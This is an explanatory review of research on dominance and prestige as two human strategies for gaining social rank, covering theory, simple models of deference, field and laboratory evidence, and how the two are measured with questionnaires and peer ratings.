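# Dominance and prestige: why some people seek status by coercion and others by earned respect

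## What dominance and prestige are

Psychologists and anthropologists who study human hierarchies distinguish two ways of gaining influence over others, dominance and prestige. People give way to a dominant person because they fear what that person can do to them, and to a prestigious person because they respect that person's skill, knowledge or success. Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, in *Two Ways to the Top* (2013), illustrate the distinction with the example of two American businessmen.

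Between 1945 and 1980, Henry Ford II built the Ford Motor Company into the second largest industrial corporation in the world. He had a reputation for erratic rages and for humiliating and punishing employees at will, and he would remind those who contradicted him: "My name is on the building." Warren Buffett, for decades the head of the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, was the richest person in the world in 2008. Business leaders regularly travelled to Nebraska to ask his advice, and he was known for trusting his executives and steering decisions only lightly. Both men reached the top, Ford largely by being feared and Buffett largely by being respected. These two examples illustrate the idea but prove little. Ford was the founder's grandson, so his career is a clearer example of using rank to intimidate than of gaining rank by intimidation.

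### Rank and deference

Social rank is the degree of influence a person has over a group's resources, conflicts and decisions. Cheng and colleagues describe differences in rank as universal, present even among the most egalitarian foragers, whose norms partly suppress them. A person can have high rank without a title. Maner and Case (2016), in *Dominance and Prestige*, contrast a general, whose troops follow his orders, with an elder scientist who commands nobody but whose opinions influence her colleagues when they debate how to run their field. Many authors call social rank "status", although social psychologists often use that word for respect alone.

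People of high rank receive deference, which Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, define as displays of respect and submission to a person's wishes. A dominant person demands deference, in Maner and Case's terms, while others give it freely to a prestigious person.

Dominance among adults seldom requires physical force. According to Cheng and colleagues, dominant people create fear by taking resources or threatening to withhold them, often unpredictably, and subordinates comply to protect something they value more, such as their safety or livelihood. Subordinates may comply without changing their opinions, whereas people who follow someone prestigious shift their own views towards that person's. These followers also sometimes go along with a wish they disagree with, because staying in favour keeps them close to someone worth learning from. Cheng (2020), in *Dominance,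 prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy*, writes that people seek out those they admire and avoid those they fear.

The distinction also makes sense to people well outside Western universities. Tracy and Witkower (2026), in *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, report a study among the Mayangna, a small-scale society in a remote part of Nicaragua. The researchers described one likely leader who was accomplished, admired and willing to share useful knowledge, and another who was willing to use aggression and intimidation to get their way. Participants reliably matched a proud posture, with the head tilted up and a slight smile, to the first description, and an expansive posture with a lowered head and no smile to the second.

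### The disagreement behind the model

For a long time researchers had two accounts of how people gain rank, and the accounts contradicted each other.

Competence accounts hold that group members form a shared view of what each person is worth to them and grant influence to match. This serves the group because people accept a hierarchy they consider fair and the ablest members get to contribute most. A good deal of evidence fits this view. Cheng and colleagues cite studies in which people gained influence by making high-quality comments, seeming expert, or giving generously to a common fund. But competence accounts also deny that bullying and intimidation can bring influence. Barkow, one of their strongest proponents, argued in 1975 that human hierarchies cannot rest on the threat of force alone.

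Conflict accounts explain status by the threat people pose to others. Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss state the strongest version of this view in *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020), where harming others, or threatening to, is both necessary and sufficient for status, and being valued is neither. Supporters can point to Hawley's studies, in which children aged three to six got control of a coveted toy as readily by grabbing and insulting as by helping and making suggestions. A 1986 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) also found that a dominant personality explained whom people saw as a leader better than intelligence did. And in one survey, about 48% of men and 45% of women gave concern for their status or reputation as the main reason for their last act of aggression.

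This evidence is inconclusive. The survey shows why people act aggressively, but not whether it worked. Adults typically dislike coercive people, while Hawley's preschoolers rated coercive classmates as more likable, so coercion that works among young children may fail among adults. The personality trait in the meta-analysis combines assertiveness with aggression, and competence theories are compatible with assertive leaders.

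Henrich and Gil-White, in *The evolution of prestige* (2001), proposed that people gain status through both dominance, meaning force or the threat of it, and prestige, meaning deference that others confer freely. They argued that humans share dominance with other primates and evolved prestige because they depend so heavily on learning from one another. Cheng and colleagues add that both strategies can work in the same group at the same time, which makes the proposal testable. If the competence account is right, dominance should have no relation to influence, or a negative one, once the analysis controls for prestige. If the conflict account is right, influence should increase with dominance and be unrelated to prestige. If the two-strategy model is right, influence should increase with each, independently of the other.

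Researchers usually report the results of such tests as one of two numbers. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two things vary together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (they always rise together). A standardized coefficient, written β, measures the link between one predictor and an outcome on a comparable scale, with the other predictors held constant.

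Cheng and colleagues found both strategies, dominance and prestige, in small groups of students who had never met. Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss later questioned whether coercion helps explain status after accounting for how much a person benefits others. In 2026, Tracy and Witkower still described both strategies as effective but noted the disagreement.

### Strategies within relationships

Cheng and colleagues define a strategy as a bundle of feelings, motives and behaviour that anyone can use, with more or less success, in a particular situation. They therefore reject reading the model as a way to sort people into dominant and prestigious types. Their example is a schoolteacher who is dominant in relation to some pupils and prestigious in relation to others in the same room. Some pupils comply out of fear because the teacher controls rewards and punishments, while others defer because they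 respect the teacher's competence and wisdom.

Prestige similarly depends on the setting. A brilliant professor may have little influence over an amateur football team, where the star player's opinion counts for more. According to Cheng, both kinds of rank come from how others perceive a person and are not intrinsic to that person.

Dominance and prestige are separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of one scale. *Dominance in humans* (Chen Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, 2022) collects correlations between the two from several studies of real groups. Most are close to zero, within a range of −0.12 to 0.17, although some other work finds a negative relation. Knowing that colleagues fear someone is therefore very little help in predicting whether they also respect that person. Some people have both dominance and prestige, such as shamans in otherwise egalitarian societies, who are often both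 feared and respected. Hawley found that children and adolescents who combine persuasion with force, whom Hawley calls "bistrategic", were the most successful at controlling resources.

Researchers still give individuals dominance and prestige scores, as if these were traits like extraversion, partly because people are fairly consistent. Someone who frightens one colleague tends to frighten others, and the members of a group largely agree about who does. Chen Zeng and colleagues report agreement between raters of around 0.8, which is very high for judgements of this sort. In an older method, borrowed from the study of primates, observers record who threatens whom without reply. Scores from that method correlate strongly with questionnaire ratings of dominance as a trait. So although dominance arises between people, some people become dominant wherever they go, perhaps helped by physical size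 or a taste for confrontation. "A dominant person" is shorthand for someone who relies on fear in many relationships, and it is harmless as long as nobody takes it to mean a fixed type.

### Office, assertiveness and hierarchy between groups

Three other ideas are easy to confuse with dominance.

Institutional power is control over rewards and punishments that comes with a formal position. An officeholder can usually frighten people, so power and dominance often occur together, but a bully among friends is dominant without holding any office. Cheng and colleagues add that power in this sense is something a person has or lacks, whereas dominance is also a way of gaining rank. Ford's line about the building drew on his family's position as much as on his temper. Chen Zeng and colleagues note that people in authority tend to turn to coercion especially when they have lost prestige, which suggests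 that some leaders use intimidation to keep a rank that respect no longer secures.

Assertiveness is harder to distinguish from dominance, because personality psychologists have long used the word "dominance" for a tendency to be forceful and self-assured. A person can speak first, speak often and hold firm without frightening anyone, but in practice assertiveness and intimidation are hard to separate. In a later review also titled *Dominance and prestige*, Maner (2017) writes that dominant members of the student groups Cheng and colleagues studied seem to have gained influence by talking more and being more assertive, while prestigious members gained it through the substance of what they contributed. If that is right, some of the influence that seems to come from intimidation may come from talking more.

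The third idea is a preference for hierarchy between groups, which psychologists measure as social dominance orientation. Despite the shared word, this is different from using coercion to gain status. Someone who believes that some classes or nations ought to stand above others may never threaten a colleague, and an office bully may hold no such belief.

### Wanting rank, trying for it and having it

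A study of rank can measure what people want, what they do or what they end up with, and these often come apart.

*The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives* (Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three motives for seeking power. The dominance motive is a desire to coerce others into doing one's will. The prestige motive is a desire for admiration and respect, mainly for skills and knowledge. The paper adds a leadership motive, the desire to take responsibility for a group and direct it to a common goal. Its examples of the three routes to power are Stalin, Stephen Hawking and Angela Merkel, respectively. Across various professions, only the leadership motive independently predicted who had reached higher ranks at work.

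Stavrova (2023), in *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it*, found that more cynical people scored higher on the dominance motive but no higher on the prestige or leadership motives. Yet they were less likely to emerge as leaders in virtual teams, and less likely to reach a leadership position among roughly 9,000 employees followed for up to ten years. People's ambitions can therefore be a misleading guide to the rank they will reach. This does not show that wanting to dominate is self-defeating, because cynicism may hold people back for unrelated reasons.

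Domineering behaviour also does not always produce dominance. In experiments by Ridgeway and others, an actor posing as a group member behaved in a domineering way and gained no influence, which competence theorists took as evidence that coercion fails. Cheng and colleagues object that participants had no reason to fear the actor, whom they either resisted or saw only on video. Such studies measure attempted dominance. To measure actual dominance, Cheng and colleagues asked members of a group how afraid they were of each of the others.

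The objection is fair, but a measure built on fear leaves out everyone who tried to intimidate the group and failed. Knowing that feared people have influence is therefore not enough to predict what an ambitious person would gain by trying to frighten others, because that also depends on how often such attempts fail. Prestige scores have the same gap, since a measure built on respect leaves out people who displayed their expertise and impressed nobody. People's own opinions about what works are not a reliable way to fill it. In a 1976 study that Cheng and colleagues cite, married couples rated an accommodating style as a useful way to gain influence, yet that style went with having less say in decisions.

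Chen Zeng and colleagues point out that providing benefits can make dominance possible later, because someone whom others have come to depend on can threaten to stop helping. An indispensable colleague may begin by earning respect and end by inspiring some fear, without any change in skill. Even so, the competence and conflict accounts imply opposite answers to the question of whether capable people who want rank mostly get it by being useful.

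## Why people defer to the feared and the skilled

Whether capable people gain rank mostly by being useful depends on why people defer to others. They defer to a bully to avoid harm and to an expert in the hope of a benefit. Simple arithmetic shows when each kind of deference is worthwhile and who can expect to gain from coercion or from skill.

### Yielding to a threat

Suppose two people want the same thing and one of them is weaker. Let V be what the prize is worth to the weaker party, C the cost to them of losing a fight, and p their chance of winning. If yielding counts as zero, fighting is worth pV − (1 − p)C on average, so the weaker party should fight only if

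pV > (1 − p)C.

If V = 10 and C = 30, fighting with a 20% chance of winning has an expected value of 2 − 24 = −22, so yielding is better. Rearranging the inequality gives p > C/(V + C), which is 30/40 here, so fighting is better only when p is above 0.75. Even someone who would probably win should yield if their chance is below that threshold and they believe the other side will fight.

The stronger party also does better without a fight. If the prize is worth 10 points to either side and losing a fight takes away 30, someone with an 80% chance of winning gains an average of 8 − 6 = 2 points by fighting, and 10 if the other person yields. Because both sides prefer submission to a fight, a settled dominance relationship can involve very little violence.

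A threat can extract only so much. At p = 0.2 and C = 30, the weaker party should give up anything they value at less than 120 and fight for anything they value more. The biologists Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) pointed out that animals in a contest often differ in what they stand to gain as well as in fighting ability. The owner of a territory has already explored it, settled its boundaries with the neighbours and built a nest, so the owner loses more by retreating than an intruder does. A weak owner may therefore fight where a weak intruder would not. Repeated demands also give the weaker party more to gain by resisting. If winning once would end a dozen demands worth 10 each, V is 120, and resisting is as good as yielding even for someone who will probably lose.

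A person who wants to dominate others can change any of these quantities. An employer whose staff have no savings and no other offers can impose a high C without using force. Allies change p, so several weak people together can bring down someone none of them could defeat alone.

When opponents are evenly matched, the inequality does not predict who will yield. At p = 0.5, with the same prize and cost, a fight is worth −10 to each, so neither wants to fight, but each wants the other to yield. The prize goes to whoever seems readier to fight, so a reputation for losing one's temper can be an advantage. This may be part of why dominant people so often act unpredictably.

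### Paying for lessons

The anthropologist Radcliffe-Brown recorded that each local group in the Andaman Islands usually had one man whose skill in hunting and warfare, generosity and even temper gave him influence over the rest. Younger men attached themselves to him, brought him presents and helped him cut canoes. Threats cannot explain this pattern. *The Big Man Mechanism* (Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, 2015) uses the case to introduce the information-goods theory, which Henrich and Gil-White had proposed in *The evolution of prestige*. The theory is so named because it treats know-how as a good that people get in exchange for deference.

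The theory starts from the fact that humans learn most of what they need from other people. Once our ancestors could copy in detail, selection favoured learners who could rank the people around them by skill or success. But the best hunter could take only a limited number of people along, so learners had to compete to be near him. Those who offered something in return, such as help, praise, gifts or a respectful hearing, got more chances to watch him and ask questions. This deference also helped newcomers decide whom to copy. A newcomer who could not yet tell a good hunter from a lucky one could start by learning from the person everyone else listened to.

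How much a man's neighbours defer to him is also a more reliable sign of his hunting skill than any single hunt, because their deference reflects many hunts that many people saw. *Acculturation and market integration are associated with greater trust*, a study of Maasai herders in Tanzania, gives this averaging as one reason to trust prestigious people.

Henrich and colleagues add that learners should copy broadly, because they seldom know what causes success. A good hunter may leave early, eat a lot of carrots, pray before shooting, put charcoal on his face and add a third feather to his arrows. A novice cannot tell which of these habits matter, so he does best to copy most of them. This would explain why prestigious people also have influence in other subjects. On Yasawa Island in Fiji, villagers who saw someone as the best yam grower were about seven times as willing to learn from that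 person about yams. They were also two to three times as willing to learn from that person about fishing and medicinal plants, even after accounting for how much they thought the person knew about those subjects.

An example with invented numbers shows how much deference a lesson is worth. Suppose a season with the best hunter would bring a learner 12 more meals over the following year than learning alone, but the hunter would lose 2 meals by taking a clumsy companion. Gifts and help worth between 2 and 12 meals would leave both better off. Now suppose the hunter can take two companions, and only two people want to come, one who would gain 12 meals and one who would gain 10. Each needs to offer only a little over 2. If a third person arrives who would gain 7, that person will offer up to 7 for a place, and the first two must match it. If a fourth arrives who would gain 11, the person who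 would gain 10 is left out, and the two who get places must each offer 10. The amount rises with the number of learners because those who get places must match the best offer from anyone left out.

A second hunter who is nearly as good reduces what the best hunter can ask of a learner. Suppose a lesson from the best hunter is worth 12 meals to the learner, and one from the second hunter is worth 9. If the second hunter asks for only 2 meals in return, the learner gains 7 by going with him, and so should give the best hunter no more than 5. Deference therefore depends on how much more an expert can teach than the next best source of the same knowledge, and an expert with many equals can expect little of it.

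Jiménez and Mesoudi argue that when a crowd defers to one person, each member has only a small chance of learning anything, so deference may hardly be worthwhile. In theory, learners should then spread out to less popular teachers, but a celebrity's admirers plainly do not. A study of more than 1,000 ethnographic texts from 60 cultures found that leaders tend to be knowledgeable or skilled, as expected, but found little sign that people copy prestigious individuals in particular. Earlier anthropologists may not have been looking for it. People may also often defer to the skilled for what they do rather than what they teach, as patients defer to a surgeon without wanting to learn surgery. Henrich and colleagues accept that people can also earn prestige by offering other benefits, such as useful friends, but argue that only the value of information explains why young children copy those whom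 others watch, or why people ask star athletes for advice on unrelated matters. Which kind of benefit matters more makes little difference to whether usefulness brings rank.

### When each strategy pays

Coercion makes more sense for people who usually win fights. Suppose a person demands something worth 10, and a fraction q of targets give in while the rest fight. Someone no stronger than the targets loses 10 on average from each fight, so the demand benefits them only if 10q − 10(1 − q) is above zero, which means more than half the targets must give in. Someone who wins 80% of fights gains 2 on average even from targets who resist, so they benefit from making the demand whatever q is.

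The group's norms can reverse this. If bystanders impose a penalty of more than 10 on anyone who bullies, coercion leaves the strongest person in the group worse off even when every target gives in. The calculation also assumes that targets have to stay. If they can move to another camp or employer, a bully soon has nobody to make demands of.

Earning respect is worthwhile when the deference a person receives outweighs the time and effort of acquiring, showing and sharing a skill. The skill has to be one that others want, lack and can recognise, and groups differ in which skills they want. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe a village of the Tsimane, who live by foraging and farming in the Bolivian Amazon. Good hunters there were highly respected, but their skill gave them no extra influence when the community met to settle a dispute. People with schooling and fluent Spanish had more influence,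 because villagers increasingly had to deal with the outside world. Norms can limit prestige as well as coercion. In the Kalahari, hunters who have had a few successes in a row take time off to avoid envy, and their companions insult the meat they bring home.

A strong person with no special skill therefore has most to gain from coercion, if the group tolerates it, and a weak expert has most to gain from prestige. People with both strength and skill can use both strategies, as Henrich and colleagues describe among the "Big Men" of Melanesia, leaders without formal office who rarely have more than 80 followers. A man first attracts a loyal core through skill in gardening, oratory, war or magic. With the core's labour he can organise feasts and trade, which attract people who don't care about his knowledge but want a share of the proceeds. Once he has enough followers, he can threaten people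 further out.

### When prestigious leaders should be generous

The man in Radcliffe-Brown's account was kind as well as skilled, and the information-goods theory alone does not explain his kindness. A skilled person could demand as much deference as learners would give for every lesson and contribute nothing to the group. Henrich and colleagues built a mathematical model to find when natural selection would favour prestigious leaders who are prosocial, meaning willing to make sacrifices that benefit the group.

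In the model, people form random groups for a single joint project, such as a turtle hunt. Each member contributes or does not, and everyone gets an equal share of the proceeds either way. Contributors always get back less from their own contribution than they put in. The leader acts first. Each follower then copies the leader with a certain probability, and otherwise does what they learned in childhood. The model excludes punishment, reputation and repeated dealings, so any cooperation has to come from copying.

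Copying can produce cooperation because it makes members of a group alike, so that contributors mostly share their proceeds with other contributors. In a large group, this effect depends on the chance that any two followers have both copied the leader, which is the copying probability squared. If followers copy half the time, this chance is 0.25, equivalent to the relatedness of half-siblings. If they copy a little over 70% of the time, it is 0.5, equivalent to full siblings. But if followers go along with the leader only for the moment, out of fear or politeness, and later return to their old habits, cooperation can spread only in very small groups. In this model, a feared leader can therefore get people to join a hunt but cannot make them more cooperative in the long run.

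A leader can gain by setting an example, even in a large group. Suppose a contribution costs 1 and produces 3 for the group to share equally, and half the followers will contribute only if the leader does. In a group of five, each contribution returns 0.6 to every member. The leader gives 1 and gets back 0.6 from that contribution plus 1.2 from the two followers who copy it. In a group of 100, each contribution returns only 0.03 to every member, but about 50 followers copy the leader, who still gets back roughly 1.5.

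Yet Henrich and colleagues conclude that selection favours especially prosocial leaders only in small groups, because a gene for generosity will sometimes also act in followers, whom nobody copies. A follower who contributes loses 0.97 in the group of 100, where there are 99 followers to one leader, but only 0.4 in the group of five, where there are four. A gene that acted only in leaders could spread in large groups too, but even a 20% chance of its acting in followers greatly narrows the conditions under which it spreads in a group of 100.

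An experiment that Henrich and colleagues describe agrees with the part of the model about going first. Players took a trivia quiz, and some then received gold stars, ribbons and applause. They next played one-off, anonymous games in pairs, in which one player chose whether to cooperate and the other responded. Starred players cooperated 55% of the time when they went first, against 33% for players without stars. When starred players went second, and had no one to influence, they cooperated only 13% of the time. Others copied a starred first player 45% of the time and an unstarred one 30% of the time, and pairs in which the starred player went first earned 80% more. Because the games involved only pairs, the experiment cannot test the prediction about group size. The drop to 13% suggests that the stars made people more willing to set an example but no kinder in general.

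The experimenters gave out the stars according to an arbitrary feature of the answer forms, but the players believed they were awarded for good quiz answers. The starred players therefore had influence because they seemed knowledgeable.

### Whether respect follows ability

If people defer in exchange for know-how, prestigious people should know more than others. Some of the best evidence that they do comes from the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Jiménez and Mesoudi report that researchers asked people to rank photographs of local men by hunting ability, then tested the men. Hunters with better reputations shot more accurately, could pull a stronger bow and knew more animal calls, but their eyesight was no sharper.

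Other field studies are less encouraging or harder to interpret. When researchers asked Tsimane villagers to name the important men in their village, 72% of the nominations went to holders of formal positions and only 2.5% cited knowledge. Men who knew more about medicinal plants received no more nominations for their personal qualities. But the question was about importance rather than respect, so the answers may reflect office more than prestige. In Fiji, the women others called wise were also the ones named as experts on medicinal plants, but the study did not test what the women knew.

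Brand and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, tested actual knowledge in groups whose members already knew each other. They recruited 30 groups of five people in Cornwall, England, including sports clubs, bands, businesses and chess clubs. Each person first answered 40 two-choice questions alone, on geography, art history, recognising languages and estimating weights. The group then answered the same questions together, with a £500 prize for the best group. Next, members voted secretly for one person to answer bonus questions for another £500 prize. They also rated one another on prestige, dominance, likeability and influence over the group's answers.

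People with more influence over the answers were rated higher on both prestige and dominance, but quiz scores predicted neither. The estimated effect of a person's score on their prestige was −0.09, with a plausible range from −0.19 to 0.01, so any positive effect is probably very small. Club members whom at least three others had named beforehand as influential, such as captains and administrators, were rated higher on both prestige and dominance. Members whom others wanted to learn from were rated higher on prestige but not on dominance, as the information-goods theory would predict.

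However, quiz scores predicted who got the vote, and prestige and dominance did not. Members had not seen each other's scores, but a few minutes of discussion were enough for them to work out who knew the answers. They trusted that person with the money but did not respect them any more for their knowledge.

Brand and Mesoudi suggest that respect in these groups depended on skill at the activity that brought them together. A chess club would respect a good chess player, whether or not that player knew how much a camel weighs. Alternatively, prestige may build up over years and not change in one evening. Their statistical model also estimates the effect of quiz scores while holding influence over the answers constant, so it would hide any respect that knowledgeable members gained by influencing the discussion. The study is good evidence that prestige does not automatically follow general knowledge,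 but it does not show whether the prestigious chess players were good at chess.

### Copying those whom others copy

Laboratory experiments can show how prestige forms among people who start with none. Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, put 269 people into online groups of up to ten to answer 100 quiz questions. On each question, players could answer for themselves or copy someone else. In the first round, players who wanted to copy could see everyone's score so far in some groups, but only meaningless ID numbers in others. In the second round, players could find out how often others had copied each person in the first round.

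Players who could see scores copied the highest scorer available 94% of the time. When the scores later disappeared, they used the record of how often each person had been copied and nearly always picked the most-copied person. They preferred scores when those were still available. When the first round had given players only ID numbers, they showed no clear preference for the most-copied person. People used prestige as a substitute for evidence of success, mainly when it had some connection to success.

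But the shortcut works only if somebody can recognise ability. In 16 of the 20 groups that had seen scores, members copied one person more than ten times. This happened in only two of the ten groups that had seen ID numbers. By chance, the three best players in the experiment, each with more than 90% of answers right, were in those ten groups. Their groupmates copied them two, three and five times.

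In *Trusting the experts*, a follow-up with 397 people, Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021) let players choose between records of popularity. Players strongly preferred to know whom others had copied on the same topic, and chose popularity on an unrelated topic only when the alternative was a random number. This fits the Cornish clubs, where members' standing in the club did not win them votes for the quiz. On two of the four topics, though, a person's overall score was a slightly better guide than their score on that topic, so players may have put too much weight on specialised expertise.

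People are less careful about whom they copy when they know less. Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) showed young children two adults who differed only in that bystanders watched one of them. According to Henrich and colleagues, seeing an adult receive attention while using one object made children about 13 times as likely to copy how that adult used a different object, and four times as likely to copy their choice of food or drink. In a later study that Jiménez and Mesoudi describe, children copied pointless actions just as readily from an ignored adult as from a watched one, so the effect is not reliable across tasks. Attention can mislead adults too. In a computer game about designing arrowheads, players copied designs that others had supposedly looked at longest. The viewing times were made up, but players kept relying on them even after real scores became available, perhaps because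 they had got used to doing so in two earlier rounds.

### Intelligence, confidence and leadership

Intelligence tests offer a broader check, since intelligence is useful in many tasks and researchers can measure it independently of reputation. Across 151 pooled samples, the correlation between intelligence and leadership is 0.21, or 0.27 after correcting for the narrow range of ability in many of the samples. The link is stronger when researchers measure intelligence by other people's impressions than when they use written tests, perhaps because people assume that whoever is in charge must be clever. The pooled correlation between tested intelligence and how effective a leader seems to others is only 0.17, so differences in intelligence account for about 3% of the differences in perceived effectiveness.

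Tested intelligence is a modest guide to who leads, but it is about as modest a guide to who does a job well. The weak link with leadership therefore does not show that groups overlook ability. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which pools data from this century, reports a correlation of 0.22 between cognitive ability and job performance, well below older estimates of 0.31 and 0.51. Much of what makes a person useful, such as experience, effort and knowledge of the task, does not appear in a test score.

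Research on overconfidence gives stronger evidence that people can gain rank without superior ability. Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012), in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, found that people who overestimated their own ability reached higher status in both short-lived and longer-lasting groups. Some of the studies were experiments, so the link doesn't arise only because high status makes people overconfident. Overconfident people gained status because their peers wrongly thought they were more competent. They tended to look calm, make eye contact and speak in a confident tone, as competent people also do. Kennedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that overconfident people kept their higher status even when their groups learned how well they had actually performed. Wanting status may also encourage overconfidence. *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence*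 (2026), which repeated one of the 2012 studies, again found that people who want status more are more overconfident.

Brand and Mesoudi found no such advantage in Cornwall, where club members who overestimated their quiz scores had neither more prestige nor more dominance. The researchers had expected overconfident members to be more dominant because earlier work connected dominance with arrogant pride. People who have known each other a long time may be less impressed by overconfidence, but the 2012 studies included longer-lasting groups, so that cannot be the whole explanation. Respect in the Cornish clubs had little to do with the quiz, and overconfidence may bring no reward when it concerns something the group does not care about.

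Being useful and seeming useful are therefore related, but a person can gain status from either. The two usually match when people can watch the work and care about the result, as with Hadza hunting or a quiz with visible scores. When performance is hidden or hard to judge, as it often is in leadership, confidence, a title or an existing following can earn deference that ability alone would not. A capable person who wants rank has equally good reasons to be useful and to make sure others notice.

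## How each strategy is measured

Most researchers now measure both dominance and prestige with a single questionnaire, the Dominance and Prestige Scales. Others measure the status people want rather than the status they attain, and anthropologists often ask villagers to name people who fit a description. A finding about "dominance" may therefore concern intimidation, assertiveness or a wish to be in charge, depending on the method.

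### The Dominance and Prestige Scales

Cheng, Tracy and Henrich developed the scales in *Pride, personality, and the evolutionary foundations of human social status* (2010). They started from a 28-item questionnaire by the psychologist Buttermore, on which people described their own dominance, prestige and general status, and used factor analysis, a technique that finds groups of questions people tend to answer alike. The final scales have eight items on dominance and nine on prestige.

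In the self-report version, people rate how well statements such as "Some people are afraid of me" describe them. In the peer version, group members rate one another on reworded items, such as "I'm afraid of him/her" for dominance and "I respect and admire him/her" for prestige. Other items cover whether the person likes control and is willing to use aggressive tactics (dominance), or whether others seek their advice and want to be like them (prestige).

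People who agree with one item on either scale tend to agree with the rest of that scale. Researchers usually measure this consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when answers are highly consistent, and they generally want it above 0.7. Among 191 students who described themselves, alpha was 0.83 for dominance and 0.80 for prestige. It was slightly higher for the peer version, at 0.88 and 0.85, among 91 men on four university sports teams who each rated five teammates. The teammates also agreed about who was dominant (0.78) and who was prestigious (0.84).

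A scale can have a high alpha and still measure more than one thing. *Structuring hierarchy concepts* (Körner, Overbeck and Schütz, 2025) reviews 67 questionnaires on power, status, dominance and prestige, and describes the Dominance and Prestige Scales as the standard instrument for the two strategies. But it repeats a criticism that the dominance items mix what people do with what they want. Someone who wants to control others but doesn't frighten them can get the same score as someone who frightens people without enjoying it.

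Körner and a different team have published a rival, the 15-item Dominance Prestige Questionnaire, which leaves out the items about what people want. *Overview and Characteristics of Scales Assessing Power, Status, Dominance, and Prestige*, the online table that accompanies the review, gives the new questionnaire 8 points out of 8 and the older scales 7.5. Körner is not a neutral reviewer, having helped to write one of the two questionnaires, but the criticism of the older scales is correct and easy to check against their items.

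### Separating a reputation from the habits of raters

Peer ratings have their own bias, because some people rate everyone highly. To deal with this, researchers have all members of a group rate one another (a round-robin design) and then apply a statistical method called the social relations model.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan each rate how much they fear the other three, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

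| Rater | Fear of Ana | Fear of Ben | Fear of Cara | Fear of Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | – | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | – | 2 | 3 |
| Cara | 2 | 4 | – | 4 |
| Dan | 1 | 4 | 1 | – |

The twelve ratings average 3, and Ben is the most frightening, with an average of 5. Cara is no more frightening than Ana. Cara's average is higher, at 2 compared with 1.67, only because Ana, the most fearful rater in the group, rates Cara but not herself.

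The social relations model corrects for this by treating each rating as a sum:

rating = group average + perceiver effect + target effect + relationship effect

The perceiver effect is a rater's general tendency to give high or low ratings. Here it is +1 for Ana, −1 for Dan and 0 for the other two. The target effect is how frightening the group finds someone, after allowing for who did the rating. It is +2 for Ben, 0 for Dan, and −1 for both Ana and Cara. Ana's expected rating of her fear of Ben is therefore 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. She gives him a 7, and the extra point is the relationship effect, which reflects how much Ben frightens Ana in particular. Cara's expected rating of Ben is 5, but she gives him a 4, so her relationship effect is −1. Ben's dominance score is his target effect, +2.

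In real data the last term also contains chance error, such as a careless answer. Researchers can separate this error from the rest of the term only if they ask about the same thing in several ways.

Cheng and colleagues used this method in 2013 with 191 students in 36 groups, who rated one another after working together for 20 minutes on a puzzle about surviving a crash on the moon. They dropped one prestige item, about whether group members want to be like the person, because it made little sense for people who had just met. Differences between the people being rated accounted for 22% of the variation in dominance ratings and 15% of the variation in prestige ratings. The rest came from raters' general habits, relationships between particular people, and error. The share due to the person being rated is typically about 30% for an easily visible trait such as extraversion, and it was 64%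 for the question of who "led the task".

These percentages are lower than the athletes' figures partly because they describe a single rater, while the athletes' figures describe the average of about five, in which individual quirks partly cancel out. By the standard formula for averaging, four ratings from the student groups would have a reliability of roughly 0.5 for dominance and 0.4 for prestige, or somewhat more once the model has removed the raters' habits. Both are still well below the athletes' 0.78 and 0.84. The athletes had been on the same team for at least four months, long enough to form a shared opinion. Since unreliable scores usually make correlations look smaller than they are, studies of people who have just met may understate how much either strategy matters.

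The theory also predicts some of the disagreement between raters. If some pupils fear a teacher and others respect them, the pupils' ratings should differ, and a single score does not show that difference.

### How much fear a high score means

Peer ratings miss people who try to intimidate others and fail. The items about aggressive tactics reduce this problem slightly, because a person can try such tactics without success, but they also make the total score a mix of attempts and results. The research assistants who watched videos of the 2013 groups rated something closer to attempts. They judged how "bossy and pushy" each student was, which a viewer can see without feeling afraid.

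The students seem to have felt little fear of one another. On a 1-to-7 scale, their average dominance score was 2.34, against 4.93 for prestige. Even a student one standard deviation above the average, which in most groups means more dominant than about five people in six, scored only 3.2, below the midpoint of 4. The "dominant" students in this much-cited experiment were people whom others found a bit more intimidating than the rest. The results are therefore much better evidence about mild intimidation among strangers who will soon go home than about bosses or gang leaders.

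Self-ratings have a different problem, because people may not know how others see them. Cheng and colleagues note that earlier research found that people judge their own status fairly accurately, but also that they tend to overrate their good qualities. Their 2010 paper cannot test the accuracy of self-ratings, because the students rated only themselves and the athletes rated only their teammates. The correlation between narcissism and prestige was similar in the students' self-ratings (0.15) and the athletes' ratings of one another (0.17). Only the first was statistically significant, because there were twice as many students. These correlations don't support the paper's suggestion that narcissists see themselves as prestigious while others do not.

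### Questionnaires about motives

Motive scales measure what people want, regardless of what they do or achieve. The questionnaire by Suessenbach and colleagues measures the dominance, prestige and leadership motives separately. One dominance item is "I enjoy bending others to my will".

Many studies instead use two parts of the Achievement Motivation Scale, a 1989 questionnaire, each with seven yes-or-no items. One dominance item is "I think I would enjoy having authority over other people", and one prestige item is "I would like an important job where people look up to me". Tackett, Brandes and colleagues gave these items to 388 people aged 13 to 18 in *Dominance and Prestige Motivations to Lead in Adolescence* (2025), the first study of the two motives before adulthood. Parents answered the same items about their children, and 563 university students were the comparison group.

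The adolescents answered consistently enough, with an alpha of 0.84 for dominance and 0.75 for prestige. Their answers correlated with their parents' at 0.40 for dominance but only 0.20 for prestige, perhaps because parents can more easily tell when a teenager likes giving orders than when one wants respect. However, a model in which the 14 answers reflect two separate motives fitted the data poorly, whether the answers came from adolescents, parents or students. Tackett and colleagues still used the two totals, to keep their results comparable with earlier work, and called for better measures.

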